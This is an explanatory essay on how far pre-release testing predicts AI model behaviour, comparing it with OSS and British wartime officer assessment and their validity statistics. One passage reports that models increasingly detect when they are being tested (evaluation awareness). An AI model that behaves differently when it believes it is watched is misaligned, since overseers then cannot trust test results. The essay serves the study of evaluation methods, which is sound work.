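# Can testing before release predict how AI systems behave when the stakes are high?

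## What would it mean for a test before release to predict later conduct?

A pre-deployment evaluation is any test of an AI model before its developer releases it or puts it to work. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, run many such tests and use the results to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. To do this, they must infer from the model's behavior in the tests how it will behave later, with people and in situations that the testers have never seen. That inference often fails. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence guided by over a hundred experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between what tests before release indicate and what models do in real use.

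Psychologists faced the same problem with people long before AI. German military psychologists, then the British Army, then the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), America's intelligence agency in the Second World War, gave recruits staged tasks to predict how they would perform as officers or agents. Gaugler, Rosenthal and colleagues (1987), in *Meta-Analysis of Assessment Center Validity*, date the method's first use in business to 1956, at the telephone company AT&T. Many organisations later checked how the people they had assessed performed, so there are decades of evidence on how far to trust such predictions.

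### Staged tasks and later outcomes

An assessment centre is a procedure in which several assessors watch candidates in several exercises, over a day or more, and pool their ratings. The International Task Force on Assessment Center Guidelines, in *Guidelines and Ethical Considerations for Assessment Center Operations* (2000), reserves the name for procedures that start from an analysis of the job, use trained observers and include at least one simulation of the work. Candidates must perform a task in the simulation, so multiple-choice questions and interviews about what they would do do not count. Indiana University Northwest's *Assessment Center Methodology* lists the usual exercises. In an "in-basket", the candidate works through a pile of tasks like those the job would bring. In a leaderless group discussion, five to seven people tackle a problem together. In a role play, the candidate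 deals with someone the job would involve.

Each staged task of this kind is a situational test, which imitates demands of the real job so that assessors can watch what the subject does. The OSS Assessment Staff explained the reasoning in *Assessment of Men* (1948) with the example of football. The real test of a player is a real game, so the best substitute is a simulated game with as many components of a real one as possible. This reasoning assumes that a person will respond to similar situations in a similar way. The OSS staff knew that this assumption holds only roughly. A person changes between one occasion and the next, no two situations are identical, and nobody could list in advance what an agent would meet in the field. The staff also conceded that they did not yet have definite evidence that lifelike tasks predicted better than conventional tests of separate skills.

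Psychologists call the later outcome a test is meant to predict the criterion. For a soldier it may be a commander's rating, for a manager salary or promotions, and for an AI model the rate at which it misbehaves after release. The criterion is itself an imperfect measurement. The OSS staff realised late that the standard for their work was each man's worth as rated "by his all too human associates". Judges of AI conduct can be even less reliable. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a case in which three certified psychiatrists rated how safely language models handled mental health. Their agreement was between .09 and .30 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so no test could predict their ratings well.

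### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as whether it can find a flaw in software, while a propensity evaluation tests what it tends to do, such as whether it makes up an answer when it doesn't have one. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction and supplies test questions for 28 propensities, including risk aversion and the need for power. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists both capabilities and propensities as sources of systemic risk, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

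A system can have the ability to behave well and still behave badly. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias. It could produce the best allocation but regularly does not. They also point out that a propensity can be too strong or too weak, whereas more of a capability only helps. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5. An overcautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so both do worse than a more moderate model that takes the even chance of $30. In the standard model of ability, the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve. Their model of propensity multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so success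 is most likely within an ideal band in the middle.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then estimated models' propensities on one set of questions and found that the estimates predicted behaviour on held-back tasks. Propensities and capabilities together predicted behaviour better than either alone. This is encouraging, but the researchers had deliberately pushed the models towards one extreme or the other. The held-back tasks were also test questions, and predicting behaviour on another test is easier than predicting it in the world.

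A single test result also means different things in capability and propensity evaluations. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion). One success is good evidence that a model can do a task, but a failure may only mean that the tester prompted it badly. We learn very little about a propensity from one success or failure, because propensity evaluations measure how often a model does something.

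### Why high stakes are hard to stage

"High stakes" here covers danger, pressure, and decisions with large or irreversible consequences. A soldier under fire faces high stakes, and so does an AI system that can move a company's money or delete its records. Such conditions are very hard to reproduce in a test, and a series of American experiments from the 1950s shows one reason.

Psychologists at the Human Resources Research Office, which studied training for the US Army, wanted to recreate the stress of combat. *Human Psychophysiological Response to Stress* (Berkun, Bialek and Berry, 1959) describes their attempts. In one, soldiers crossed rope bridges about 60 feet up while explosions went off and live rounds passed overhead. Every visiting observer found the scene convincing, but the soldiers' performance showed little effect of stress, and most of them reported excitement and enjoyment.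 In another, one group endured three days and nights of harassment with little sleep and cold rations, while a control group played cards and read. If anything, the control group was more upset. The team concluded that soldiers generally believed the Army would not expose them to real harm outside combat. It then staged accidents that the soldiers believed were real.

The bridges had what testers call face validity, meaning they looked right to an onlooker, but the subject did not believe in the danger. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), a paper on AI testing, distinguishes ecological validity, which is how closely a test setting approximates real use, from construct validity, which is whether the test measures the intended property.

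A similar difficulty can arise with AI models even if they have nothing like fear. Testers cannot let a model cause a real catastrophe to see whether it would, so they have to fake one, and the model may notice that it is fake. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real deployment, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. The test itself can also be dangerous, because finding out whether a model could help with a weapon may require prompting it to do part of the work.

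### How to read a validity coefficient

The usual measure of how well a test predicts is the validity coefficient, which is the correlation, written r, between scores on the test and scores on the criterion. It is 0 when there is no linear relation and 1 when the relation is perfect. Take r = .37, the average that Gaugler and colleagues arrived at for assessment centres, and suppose that both sets of scores follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. The chance that someone who scores above the median on the test also ends up above the median later is then

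1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

a formula that Wuensch (2015), in *CL: The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, takes from the psychologist William Dunlap. The arcsine of .37 is about .379, and dividing by π gives .121, so the chance is 62%. Of 100 subjects who score above the median, about 62 turn out above the median later, against 38 of 100 who score below it. The same 62% is the chance that the better scorer of two people picked at random will also do better afterwards. For comparison, Wuensch quotes Karl Pearson's data of 1896 on the heights of fathers and sons, where r was .40 and the chance 63%. An organisation that hires hundreds of people gains a good deal from odds like these. They are thin comfort to someone who has to be sure of one particular candidate.

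Errors of measurement make r smaller than the relation behind it. The attenuation formula expresses this:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement on a scale from 0 to 1, for instance how well two supervisors agree about the same person. In an invented example, a follow-up study uses a perfectly reliable test and finds an observed r of .37 with a criterion reliability of .50. The true r is then .37 divided by √.50, or about .52. Gaugler and colleagues had already corrected their own .37 for unreliable criteria, so correcting it again would count the same error twice. They assumed a reliability of .61 for ratings on the job, and at that level even a perfect test could reach an observed r of only about .78. They did not correct for errors in the assessment because the result would describe a perfectly reliable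 assessment, which nobody has.

Range restriction also lowers r. An employer can usually follow up only the people it hired, who differ less than the applicants did. If r is .37 among all applicants and the employer hires the top-scoring half, r among those hired falls to about .23, though the test is no worse. AI developers create the same problem when they retrain or hold back models that do badly on a test, because nobody then sees how those models would have behaved in use.

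Criterion contamination raises r when the people who judge or shape the outcome know the assessment result. A manager who has read that a recruit did brilliantly may rate her generously or give her better assignments, so the forecast comes true partly because the manager knew about it. Statisticians can correct for range restriction if they know how strict the selection was, but there is no standard correction for contamination. The safest remedy is to withhold the results from the people who will later judge the outcome. With AI, knowing the result can also make the forecast wrong, as it should when a developer repairs a fault found in testing.

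### Three things one might forecast

An evaluator may want to rank several subjects by how well they will do, as an employer does with applicants, and r is a suitable measure of success at this. A crude score may be enough for ranking. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examines HELM Safety, which averages a model's results on five sets of test questions into one number, and accepts that such a number can rank models by overall safety. But several underlying dimensions did far better than one at predicting how models answer questions outside the data used to fit the prediction.

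Forecasting how often a given act will occur is harder, and a high correlation between forecasts and outcomes does not show that the forecasts are accurate. If a test puts every rate at a tenth of its true value, the correlation is perfect but every forecast is badly wrong. Forecasts of rates should be judged by their calibration, which is how close the predicted rate is to the actual one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) separately check whether a forecast got the direction of change right, how close it came to the actual rate, and whether any important misbehaviour appeared that was missing from their list.

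A test may also be meant to predict whether a rare disaster will occur at all. Ordinary sampling helps little because a test of ten thousand conversations will most likely contain no instance of an act that occurs once in a million. Testers therefore build situations designed to provoke the act. Williams and colleagues criticise much about conventional evaluations but still consider them crucial for this purpose. A provoked failure proves that the act is possible, but testers cannot estimate how often it will happen unless they also know how often the provoking situation will arise. If no failure occurs, the result covers only the situations the testers built.

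### People and models as subjects

The comparison between a recruit and an AI model is basically sound. In both cases the tester samples behaviour in a few situations and infers from it to many others, and unreliable criteria or selective follow-up distort the evidence in the same way. In some respects the tester of a model is much better placed. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that an AI system can answer thousands of test questions, which a person usually can't do. A tester can also copy a model exactly, start every copy without memory of the last trial, change one word of the situation and see what difference it makes. Unlike a soldier, a fixed model has only its input to go on. If a test reproduced the whole input from a real occasion, the model would respond as it would on that occasion, apart from the randomness in how it generates text. Williams and colleagues use this by taking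 real past conversations and having an unreleased model write the next reply.

But a model's inputs, and sometimes the model itself, may change after the test, because developers update models, rewrite their standing instructions and connect them to new tools. People also change after an assessment, though rarely overnight and never all in the same way at once. Scale also weakens the comparison between testing a model and assessing a person. A mistake about one recruit puts one unsuitable person in the field, whereas a released model takes part in millions of conversations. Bengio and colleagues warn that a few models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one can spread to everything that depends on it. A failure rate that would be negligible in a single employee may therefore cause a steady stream of incidents in a widely used model.

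Correlations for AI models are also hard to compare with those for people. A validity coefficient for people is calculated across many individuals, and the OSS staff had ratings from the field on more than a thousand. A developer releases only a handful of major models in a year, too few for a correlation across models to mean much. AI researchers can instead correlate across kinds of misbehaviour, asking whether the acts that were common in the test were also common after release. That is a reasonable question, but some misbehaviours are thousands of times more common than others, so a test that merely sorts the common from the rare can produce a very high r. Comparing that r with the .37 for assessment centres would not show that AI models are easier to predict than people.

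## How did assessors stage situations to reveal conduct under pressure?

The OSS Assessment Staff credited Max Simoneit and other German military psychologists with the first large-scale use of the kind of test it used, but it borrowed mainly from the British. It adopted their practice of having staff and candidates live together in the countryside during the tests. It also adopted the leaderless group, in which assessors give several people a joint task and put nobody in charge.

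The British Army introduced its War Office Selection Boards in 1942. Its training units had been sending many officer cadets back to the ranks, and people blamed this for low morale. *From the Science of Selection to Psychologising Civvy Street* (White, 2016) traces the boards to an unlikely alliance between the Army and psychiatrists from the Tavistock Clinic, where psychoanalysts treated patients one at a time. The boards combined interviews, questionnaires, intelligence tests, word association and thematic apperception, in which candidates made up stories about pictures. A Military Testing Officer, a captain or major, ran the leaderless tasks.

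By late 1943 the OSS was recruiting fast without a uniform way to screen people. *The Office of Strategic Services Psychological Selection Program* (Banks, 1995) describes reports that a significant number of the people the OSS sent overseas could not adjust to the danger and stress. In October an OSS official in London who had visited a British board suggested setting up a similar unit in America. Station S took its first candidates that December, on a country estate forty minutes outside Washington.

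The Americans had a harder job than the British boards, which each judged candidates for a single type of work. The OSS needed saboteurs, script writers, undercover agents and pigeon handlers, and its assessors usually had only a phrase such as "news analyst" or "team member" to tell them what a candidate would do. The staff admitted that at first they imagined the rest from films and Somerset Maugham's spy stories. They settled on rating everyone from 0 to 5 on general qualities, eventually seven of them: motivation, energy and initiative, practical intelligence, emotional stability, social relations, leadership, and security, which meant the ability to keep secrets and mislead others. They also rated physical ability, observation and propaganda skill for jobs that needed them.

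### The case for sampling behaviour

The staff called their approach "organismic". An organismic assessor sets a whole task, under conditions somewhat like those in the field, and watches how the candidate puts the component operations together. Single judges are unreliable, so each task needs two or three competent observers, which makes the method expensive. The staff contrasted this with an "elementalistic" approach, in which the assessor breaks a job into its component operations, devises a standard test for each, and combines the scores by a formula. A technician can score these tests objectively, and a large group can often take them at once.

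The OSS Assessment Staff thought staged situations were worth the money because effective action depends on combining several abilities. To get a load across a river, a person has to size up the situation, choose a method, put the steps in order and enlist other people. Separate scores for these abilities don't show how well he combines them. The staff compared such a score to the measurement of one muscle contraction in a golfer's drive. They also distrusted written answers, because men who did well on a written test of mechanical comprehension could be below average at solving mechanical problems with their hands. In addition, standard tests were best at picking out the plainly unfit, and most of the recruits had already proven their ability. The staff cited a precedent from the Book of Judges, in which Gideon picks three hundred warriors by the way they drink from a stream.

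Because lifelike tasks were still unproven, the staff at Station S also used intelligence tests, health questionnaires and a test in which candidates completed a hundred unfinished sentences. To rate social relations alone, they drew on six kinds of evidence, including the candidates' opinions of one another. A clinical interview of about an hour and a half, in which the candidate talked about his life, contributed most to the final ratings. We therefore cannot tell from those ratings how well the staged tasks would have worked by themselves.

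### Three days under observation

Candidates came in classes of about eighteen. Before leaving Washington, each took a false "student" name and changed his clothes for army fatigues, so that nobody could tell a colonel from a sergeant. At the station, the director told them to invent a cover story, with a false birthplace, education, occupation and home, and to keep it up with staff and classmates. They could tell the truth only when a staff member explicitly agreed to "X conditions", as for the interview.

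The assessors ate with the candidates, slept in the same house and sometimes tried to trick them into breaking cover. They noted how a man climbed down from the truck and whether he stumbled over his new name. On the first evening, the candidates completed tests and questionnaires from seven until nearly midnight. The staff then split the class into groups of about six, with three assessors to each. The three assessors independently rated every candidate in their group on each staged task, then agreed on a joint mark.

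The next morning the groups went down to the Brook, a quiet stream with banks about eight feet apart. Their instructions described it as a raging torrent. They had to get a log across and bring back a rock, treating the log as a delicate range-finder and the rock as a box of percussion caps. They had three lengths of rope, a pulley, a barrel without ends and some boards, none long enough to span the water. They had ten minutes to plan, and then they were timed. Some groups tied boards together into a bridge, and others swung across on a rope from a tree. The fastest group took four minutes, while some had not finished after an hour.

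The assessors judged energy by who volunteered to climb or cross, and intelligence by who saw that two boards tied together would be long enough. They judged social relations by how a man criticised other people's ideas and how he reacted when they rejected his. They found leadership the most interesting quality to watch because the leader could change during the exercise. Someone better with ropes might take over from the man who had steered the discussion, or a quiet member might displace a loud one by making a suggestion that worked. The staff came to distinguish pushing for the lead from leading well.

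The group then went straight to the Wall, which was ten feet high and had a second wall hidden eight feet behind it. The men were to imagine a canyon between the walls and Japanese soldiers in pursuit. They had to get themselves and a heavy log, which now stood for a bazooka, over both walls, with no time set aside for planning. The usual solution was to slide the log across on a board and use it as a bridge. The assessors rated the same qualities as at the Brook and looked for changes in the men's behavior as they started fresh on a new task. Often the first man to the top took charge because he could see the gap. If he had nothing else to offer, he lost his authority once others climbed up beside him.

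Each candidate did the Construction task without his group. He had ten minutes to build a five-foot cube with diagonal braces out of poles, blocks and pegs. One man could not do this in the time, so he was to supervise two helpers and leave the manual work to them. The helpers, known as Kippy and Buster, were in fact junior staff. Kippy dawdled and did nothing without a specific order. Buster criticised the plan, mocked the candidate's accent or baldness, pried into his cover story and kicked apart any joint that lacked a peg. Secret rules required both to carry out explicit instructions, so a patient leader who gave each a definite job could make some progress, though no candidate ever finished the cube.

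The assessors were mainly interested in the candidate's emotional stability, though he thought he was there to show leadership. They watched whether he could stay civil and keep working while the cube fell apart. They also rated his leadership, his energy and his treatment of the helpers. Some men tried to do everything alone, some ended up taking orders from the helpers, and more than one hit a helper. Afterwards a friendly staff member asked the candidate what he had made of the exercise. This helped to calm him down and let the assessors find out how much he had understood, since a man who had seen through the helpers had faced an easier test.

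Critics said the task revealed nothing important because many candidates saw it as an artificial test. The staff replied that more candidates admitted to forgetting themselves than claimed not to have taken it seriously, and they pointed to the lost tempers and the blows. This is good evidence that the anger was real, though much weaker evidence of how a candidate would behave in Burma, where his colleagues might be slow or rude but would seldom sabotage his work.

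The Stress Interview took place that evening. The candidate read a scenario in which a night watchman had caught him going through secret files in a government office where he did not work. He had twelve minutes to invent an innocent explanation. Then he went down to the basement, where a spotlight shone in his face and a barely visible panel questioned him for ten minutes. The rules forbade him to say that he did not know or could not remember. The questioner began gently, then sped up, shouted, jumped between topics and misquoted the candidate's own figures back to him. In one trick, the questioner got him to agree, point by point, that he was a healthy citizen with no dependants, no essential job and no place in the armed services, then asked for his draft classification. Almost any answer contradicted something he had said. At the end the panel told every candidate that he had failed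 and watched how he reacted.

The assessors looked for sweating, stammering, long silences and restless hands, and they judged whether the story was plausible and ingenious. The candidate, who thought the test was over, then went upstairs to a sympathetic listener, who gave him an easy chair and a cigarette and coaxed him into talking about his real life. More than half of the candidates gave something away. The staff had based this second conversation on a maxim of secret agents that people are most likely to betray secrets when they relax after strain.

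One case shows how hard such results are to interpret. A refugee from Europe had once talked his way out of questioning by the Gestapo. The Stress Interview disturbed him so much that he asked to leave, lay awake that night and fainted during another task the next morning. The staff judged him completely unfit to work under cover in Europe, giving more weight to his reaction to the mock interrogation than to his success in the real one. They may have been right, since the earlier experience could have left him less able to bear another, and he wanted to leave.

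Leaderless tasks favour assertive people, so on the second day the assessors put selected candidates in charge, one at a time. They adapted several of these problems from the British boards. In the Blown Bridge problem, a hidden staff member fired blank cartridges while the group was crossing a gap on planks, and the assessors noted whether the leader looked after his men or only himself. Groups worked through another problem, Killing the Mayor, on a sand-table model of a town in occupied France. The examiner called out the passing hours and introduced a hunter who stumbled on the group. Some leaders chose to kill him, while others chose to tie him up or let him go. Every choice later brought a German patrol into the woods, so every group met much the same emergency.

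That evening the staff served liquor, partly to see who could not hold it and who talked too much. On the last morning the candidates named the classmates they would want to lead them on a dangerous mission and those they would avoid socially, and wrote character sketches of the five they knew best.

### From observations to a verdict

On the third day the staff met from half past three until ten, with a break for supper, to decide on the whole class. Two assessors had already written a sketch of each candidate, covering his past, his conduct at the station and the reasons for their recommendation. In the last year these sketches ran to about eight hundred words. The assessors read each sketch aloud, and their colleagues challenged any generalisation that lacked evidence. The staff then settled the candidate's ratings and decided whether to recommend him.

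The OSS Assessment Staff preferred discussing their judgments to averaging them because they believed that assessors judge better after hearing what others have seen. They knew that a forceful or popular colleague could sway the others, but expected such influences to balance out in a group of five or more. They called this a hypothesis, and it may not hold, because an assessor who is persuaded by a colleague no longer provides a separate check on that colleague.

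The staff also deliberately interpreted each piece of behaviour in light of everything else they knew about the man, and did not regard Construction, for instance, as an independent measure of emotional stability. This probably gave them a fuller picture of each man, but it also meant that a poor impression at the Brook could affect how they interpreted everything he did afterwards.

### Danger that nobody could stage

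Station S reproduced several features of work in the field well. The frustration at Construction was real, as was the time pressure in the Stress Interview and at the Mined Road, where a leader had ten minutes to get his group across a strip of ground that they could not touch. Candidates were often confused too, since many had little idea what organisation they were joining, and none could be sure which friendly conversations were traps. They also had something to lose, because the OSS seldom kept anyone for overseas work whom the station had turned down.

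The exercises could make candidates truly angry or ashamed, but they were unlikely to make them fear death. The torrent was shallow water, the mines did not exist and the cartridges were blanks, and candidates had little reason to think that the staff would let them die. Soldiers whom Army researchers later sent across rope bridges likewise assumed that the Army would not let them die. A candidate who kept his temper with Buster had therefore not shown that he would stay calm when an enemy patrol found him.

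Three days could not imitate months of isolation either. According to a message from the field in China, some of the men who spent three to six months without seeing an American installation had broken down. The staff recognised that a candidate could suppress laziness, moodiness or irritability for a few days. They also tried to stop strain from building up. After each upsetting task somebody helped the candidate recover his confidence, and on the evening of the Stress Interview the questioner came up to the living room to joke about it. This was humane and kept the candidates cooperative, but the assessors saw only how people took a series of short shocks with help after each one, which an agent alone behind enemy lines would not have had.

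Mistakes at the station also had minor consequences. When somebody dropped the rock or a teammate into the brook, the group laughed about it on the walk back. A leader in the field who misjudged a river crossing could lose some of his men and still have to lead the rest, and nothing at Station S showed how a candidate would behave in that situation.

### What companies kept

Civilian employers took up the method after the war. White notes that the British Civil Service and Unilever used versions of the Army's boards. Banks describes the OSS programme as the precursor of the assessment centres that many large corporations later used, usually for senior posts. These employers still staged exercises, but with little physical stress and few of the walls, torrents and spotlights used in wartime.

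The typical corporate exercises nevertheless resemble some of the exercises at Station S. Candidates for intelligence work there took a paper exercise called SIX-2, which consisted of a map and four invented military documents. They had thirty-five minutes to list every item that bore on a possible Japanese advance and grade it as probably true, possibly true or rumour. They then had ten minutes to write a fifty-word dispatch. The corporate in-basket exercise similarly gives the candidate a manager's letters and memos, and the assessors study what he treats as urgent, what he delegates and whether he sees which papers affect one another.

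The group discussion is an indoor version of the leaderless group exercise. Station S already used one, in which candidates discussed America's postwar problems for forty minutes. The assessors noted who drew the others in, who kept to the point and who could take criticism. In a business game, a team runs an imaginary firm and decides what to buy, make and sell while the organisers change the market or bring in new information. The examiner at the sand table made similar changes when he introduced the hunter and the patrol.

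Companies could leave out physical danger because a manager's job rarely involves it. Much of the job's difficulty comes from time pressure, incomplete information and disagreement with colleagues, which an employer can stage in a meeting room. An employer can also study the job before designing the exercises, which the OSS staff never had time to do properly. But consequences are as hard to stage in an office as they were at the Brook, since a candidate who closes an imaginary factory does not have to face the people who worked there.

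## How well did wartime assessment predict performance in the field?

The OSS staff were slow to check their predictions because selection took up all their time in the early months. They later organised a proper follow-up, but the end of the war cut it short. They still obtained usable reports on 1,189 of the 2,748 assessed men and women who had gone overseas. The results disappointed the staff, who concluded that none of their calculations showed the system to be of great value and finished the follow-up less certain of its worth than when they began.

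### Four ways to judge an agent's work

Nobody in the OSS had defined success in the field, so the assessment staff tried four measures of their own. First, some assessors went to the theatres of war and interviewed each person's commanding officer and, where they could, several colleagues. Second, commanders filled in a confidential form whenever a subordinate left for home, and the staff graded their remarks as low, medium or high. Third, interviewers at a reassignment centre questioned people who had just returned. These interviewers had the commander's form but not the original assessment. Fourth, the staff gave returning members of the OSS a list of names and asked them to rate everyone they knew. The staff accepted these ratings only if at least three reasonably reliable informants had described the person.

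The table gives the correlation between each of these appraisals and the assessors' job rating, their forecast of how well the candidate would do the proposed job. Station S ran the three-day programme, and Station W ran a one-day programme. The number of people is in brackets.

| Source of the appraisal | Station S (three days) | Station W (one day) |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors' interviews overseas | .37 (88) | .53 (83) |
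| Returning colleagues | .19 (93) | .21 (173) |
| Commanders' written remarks | .23 (64) | .15 (158) |
| Interviews at the reassignment centre | .08 (53) | .30 (178) |

All eight correlations are positive, but most are low. With a correlation of .08, someone the assessors placed in the top half had a 53% chance of being in the top half overseas, compared with 50% by chance. The samples were small because Station S gave no job ratings until its forty-fifth class. The correlation of .37 came from only 88 people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .17 to .54.

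The answer depends on which appraisal is trusted. The staff considered the overseas interviews the most valid method before they saw any results, and they admitted that the higher correlations made them more inclined to think so. But the interviewers were also assessors, and may have looked for the same things in people as their colleagues at the stations. They were unlikely to remember individual verdicts, because the records stayed in Washington, many of the people were strangers to them, and candidates had used false names during assessment. Criterion contamination in the strict sense, where knowing the original verdict influences the later appraisal, was therefore probably slight, but a shared way of judging people could still have raised the correlations.

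Few of the people whom the assessors passed did badly in the field. In the overseas interviews, 30 of the 359 people from Station S (8.4%) got an unsatisfactory rating, as did 6% of those from Station W. But nobody had recorded how many unassessed people failed, so these low rates don't show that assessment worked. Failure also depended heavily on where a person worked. In an early study of six OSS branches in Europe, four had no unsatisfactory people, while one had 14%, which the staff attributed to that branch's chaotic working conditions.

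### One day did as well as three

Station W's correlations were higher than Station S's on three of the four appraisals, but the differences were small enough to be chance, and the two stations assessed different sorts of people. Station S got the candidates the branches were least sure about. 43% of its people were meant for work behind enemy lines, against 15% at Station W, where three-quarters were bound for rear bases. So the comparison does not prove that Station W's shorter programme was better. Still, Station S's two extra days of observation brought no visible gain in accuracy, and the staff estimated that a team that could assess a thousand candidates a year in the long programme could assess over two thousand in the short one.

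The staff blamed their ignorance of the jobs. They argued that it was useless to describe a candidate more precisely than they could describe the work he would do. If an assessor discovers that a man is patient with subordinates but quarrels with equals, this matters a great deal if the man will share a hut with one other agent, and very little if he will run an office. An assessor who knows only that the man will do "intelligence work" cannot tell how much it matters.

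They also suspected that the extra days had done some harm. The longer programme turned up childhood troubles and hidden anxieties, which assessors tended to hold against a candidate. But psychologists had studied such things almost entirely in patients, and nobody knew how common they were among highly effective people. The assessors at Station W may have judged better because they learned less about candidates' troubles and anxieties.

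As the staff said, this is only a conjecture. They still recommended the three-day programme for the future because they expected psychologists to learn through research how to use the additional information. That is a good reason to run a long programme as an experiment, but it doesn't justify an employer trusting the programme's results more than a shorter one's in the meantime.

### Jobs that changed on arrival

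Many people never did the job the OSS had assessed them for. One Station S report recommended that a man use his special skills but stay out of any post that would expose his limited intellect and his difficulty with people. In an emergency, the OSS made him commanding officer of a station, then an intelligence officer. He failed completely at both, and the follow-up counted him as a mistake by the assessors.

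To see how much such cases mattered, the staff separated out the people who had done the planned job. For this group, the correlation between Station S's job rating and the returning colleagues' appraisal was .39, compared with .19 for everybody. At Station W it was .29, compared with .21. The higher correlations make sense, since the forecasts were about performance in the planned job. But the .39 comes from only 31 people, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about .04 to .65. People who kept their planned jobs may also have worked in better-organised units, where performance depended more on ability and less on luck.

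Recruits could fail even in the right job, for reasons no assessor could have foreseen. The OSS recruited one man, whom the staff call Stub, because he knew many influential residents of an occupied stretch of the Chinese coast. He had strong prejudices but got on with most people at Station S. In China he was paired with a man who held opposite views on tactics, and they quarrelled so violently that the OSS abandoned the mission. The staff estimated that perhaps one in a hundred people with a middling assessment would meet the one situation they could not manage.

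### The trait that the stress tests were meant to reveal

Construction and the Stress Interview were meant largely to show how well a candidate controlled his emotions, but the assessors' ratings of emotional stability barely predicted stability in the field. The median correlation was .08 across both stations and the three appraisals that covered personality. The correlations with commanders' ratings were negative, at −.14 for Station S and −.07 for Station W. The median was .06 for social relations and .32 for intelligence. Station S's ratings of intelligence correlated .53 with those of returning colleagues.

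Assessors and colleagues meant different things by stability, which was part of the trouble. Some colleagues called a man stable because he was good company over a drink. Colleagues also judged people who had been under very different amounts of strain. The staff illustrated this with two men whom Station S had rated slightly below average. One went to a quiet desk in London and was rated high for stability. The other went behind enemy lines in Malaya, showed signs of breaking down and was rated low. Even if the assessors were right about both men, the correlation would not have shown it.

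The assessors also made real mistakes in individual cases. Staff members compared 36 reports from Station S with what colleagues overseas had said about the same people. They judged that the description of the person and the forecast were both essentially right in 24 cases and both wrong in four. They then studied 20 cases, including all the clear errors, and found that the assessors had badly overrated eight people and badly underrated three.

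Four of the eight were energetic, outgoing men who cared mainly about their own profit or pleasure. One later faced a court martial for looting and stealing. The assessors had mistaken their lack of inhibition for emotional stability and, in the staff's words, "fell prey to the candidates' salesmanship". The other four were unstable or immature, which the assessors had missed or excused. The assessors had also rated eight people too low, either badly or slightly, and suspected instability was the main reason in four of those cases. The cases of both kinds came mostly from the early classes, and many of the candidates had stayed only briefly, so we can't use them to estimate how common each mistake was. But they suggest that the assessors noticed anxiety more readily than recklessness.

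The results for intelligence allow a rough check on the staff's belief in lifelike tasks. At Station S, the group discussion, a lifelike task, correlated .44 with colleagues' later ratings of intelligence. The interview also correlated .44, and a vocabulary test correlated .38. The gap between the group discussion and the vocabulary test is far too small to establish that watching people in action predicts more than a cheap written test.

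### Appraisers who disagreed

Low correlations can mean that either the assessors or the appraisers judged badly, and many of the appraisers certainly did. When several returning colleagues rated the same person's work, their agreement was only .30 to .41. Officers and enlisted men sometimes gave such different accounts of a man that the staff could reach no conclusion about him. The four kinds of appraisal were supposed to measure the same thing, but their correlations with one another were between .46 and .59.

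Commanders were especially generous. About three-quarters of their ratings fell in the top two of five categories, and 2% in the lowest. One officer gave the highest mark four times out of five. Another commander sent in so many glowing reports that his superior asked why such a perfect unit had not accomplished more. Some filled in a whole group's forms in one sitting, or left the job to a deputy who barely knew the people being rated.

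We can estimate how much this lowered the correlations. The four appraisals correlated with one another at .52 on average, which we can use as an estimate of each one's reliability. Station S's four correlations average .22. Dividing by the square root of .52 raises that average to .30, and the same correction raises Station W's from .30 to .41. These correlations are respectable but not very impressive for a method that took a dozen professionals three days.

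Another of the staff's checks was less favorable to the assessors. The staff had recorded how much they trusted each appraisal, and they expected the forecasts to agree better with the appraisals they trusted more, but this did not happen. This may only mean that the staff could not tell a good appraisal from a bad one, since informants agreed with one another almost as poorly about the cases in which the staff had high confidence. Still, the check could have supported the staff's attempt to blame poor appraisals for the forecasts' weak results, and it did not.

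### The British boards

The War Office Selection Boards did not judge candidates consistently, which limited how well their verdicts could predict performance. In an early experiment, two boards assessed matched groups of candidates, and one passed 23% while the other passed 48%. *Personnel Selection in the British Forces* (Vernon and Parry, 1949) describes a second experiment, in which 116 candidates went through two boards a fortnight apart. The boards' verdicts correlated .67, and each board rejected or deferred about a fifth of the candidates the other passed.

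Training improved agreement between assessors. In 1945 two teams of experienced staff, using common methods, watched or interviewed the same 125 candidates without conferring, and their overall judgments correlated .80. The correlation was .86 for the officers who ran the practical tasks, but only .65 for the psychiatrists and .65 for the presidents who chaired the boards. Some of the improvement over .67 may have come from the design, because both teams saw the candidates on the same occasion, so day-to-day changes in a candidate's performance could not cause disagreement. The experiment is also weak evidence against the OSS staff's faith in discussion, since assessors agreed at least as well when they worked alone as when they collaborated. However, nobody followed the candidates up, so we do not know which way of working produced more accurate judgments.

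Most of the evidence that the boards could predict anything came from officer training. In 1942, when some of the new boards were working alongside the old interview-based ones, researchers compared about 1,200 cadets from both. Training staff rated 34.5% of the new boards' cadets above average and 25.2% below average or failing. For the old boards' cadets, the figures were 22.1% and 36.6%. Vernon and Parry point out that the difference is smaller than it looks, equivalent to a correlation of perhaps .2.

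It may be smaller still. According to Vernon and Parry, the instructors did not know which board had chosen each cadet. But Reeve, who carried out more than seventy studies of the boards between 1947 and 1951, learned from the researchers that they did know. They had led the discussions in which the instructors gave their ratings, so they could have influenced the result without meaning to. Reeve also noted that the new boards used an intelligence test, which could account for the whole difference even if the leaderless groups and the psychiatrists contributed nothing. The government nonetheless relied on the study in the House of Lords in 1948 to defend similar boards for the Civil Service.

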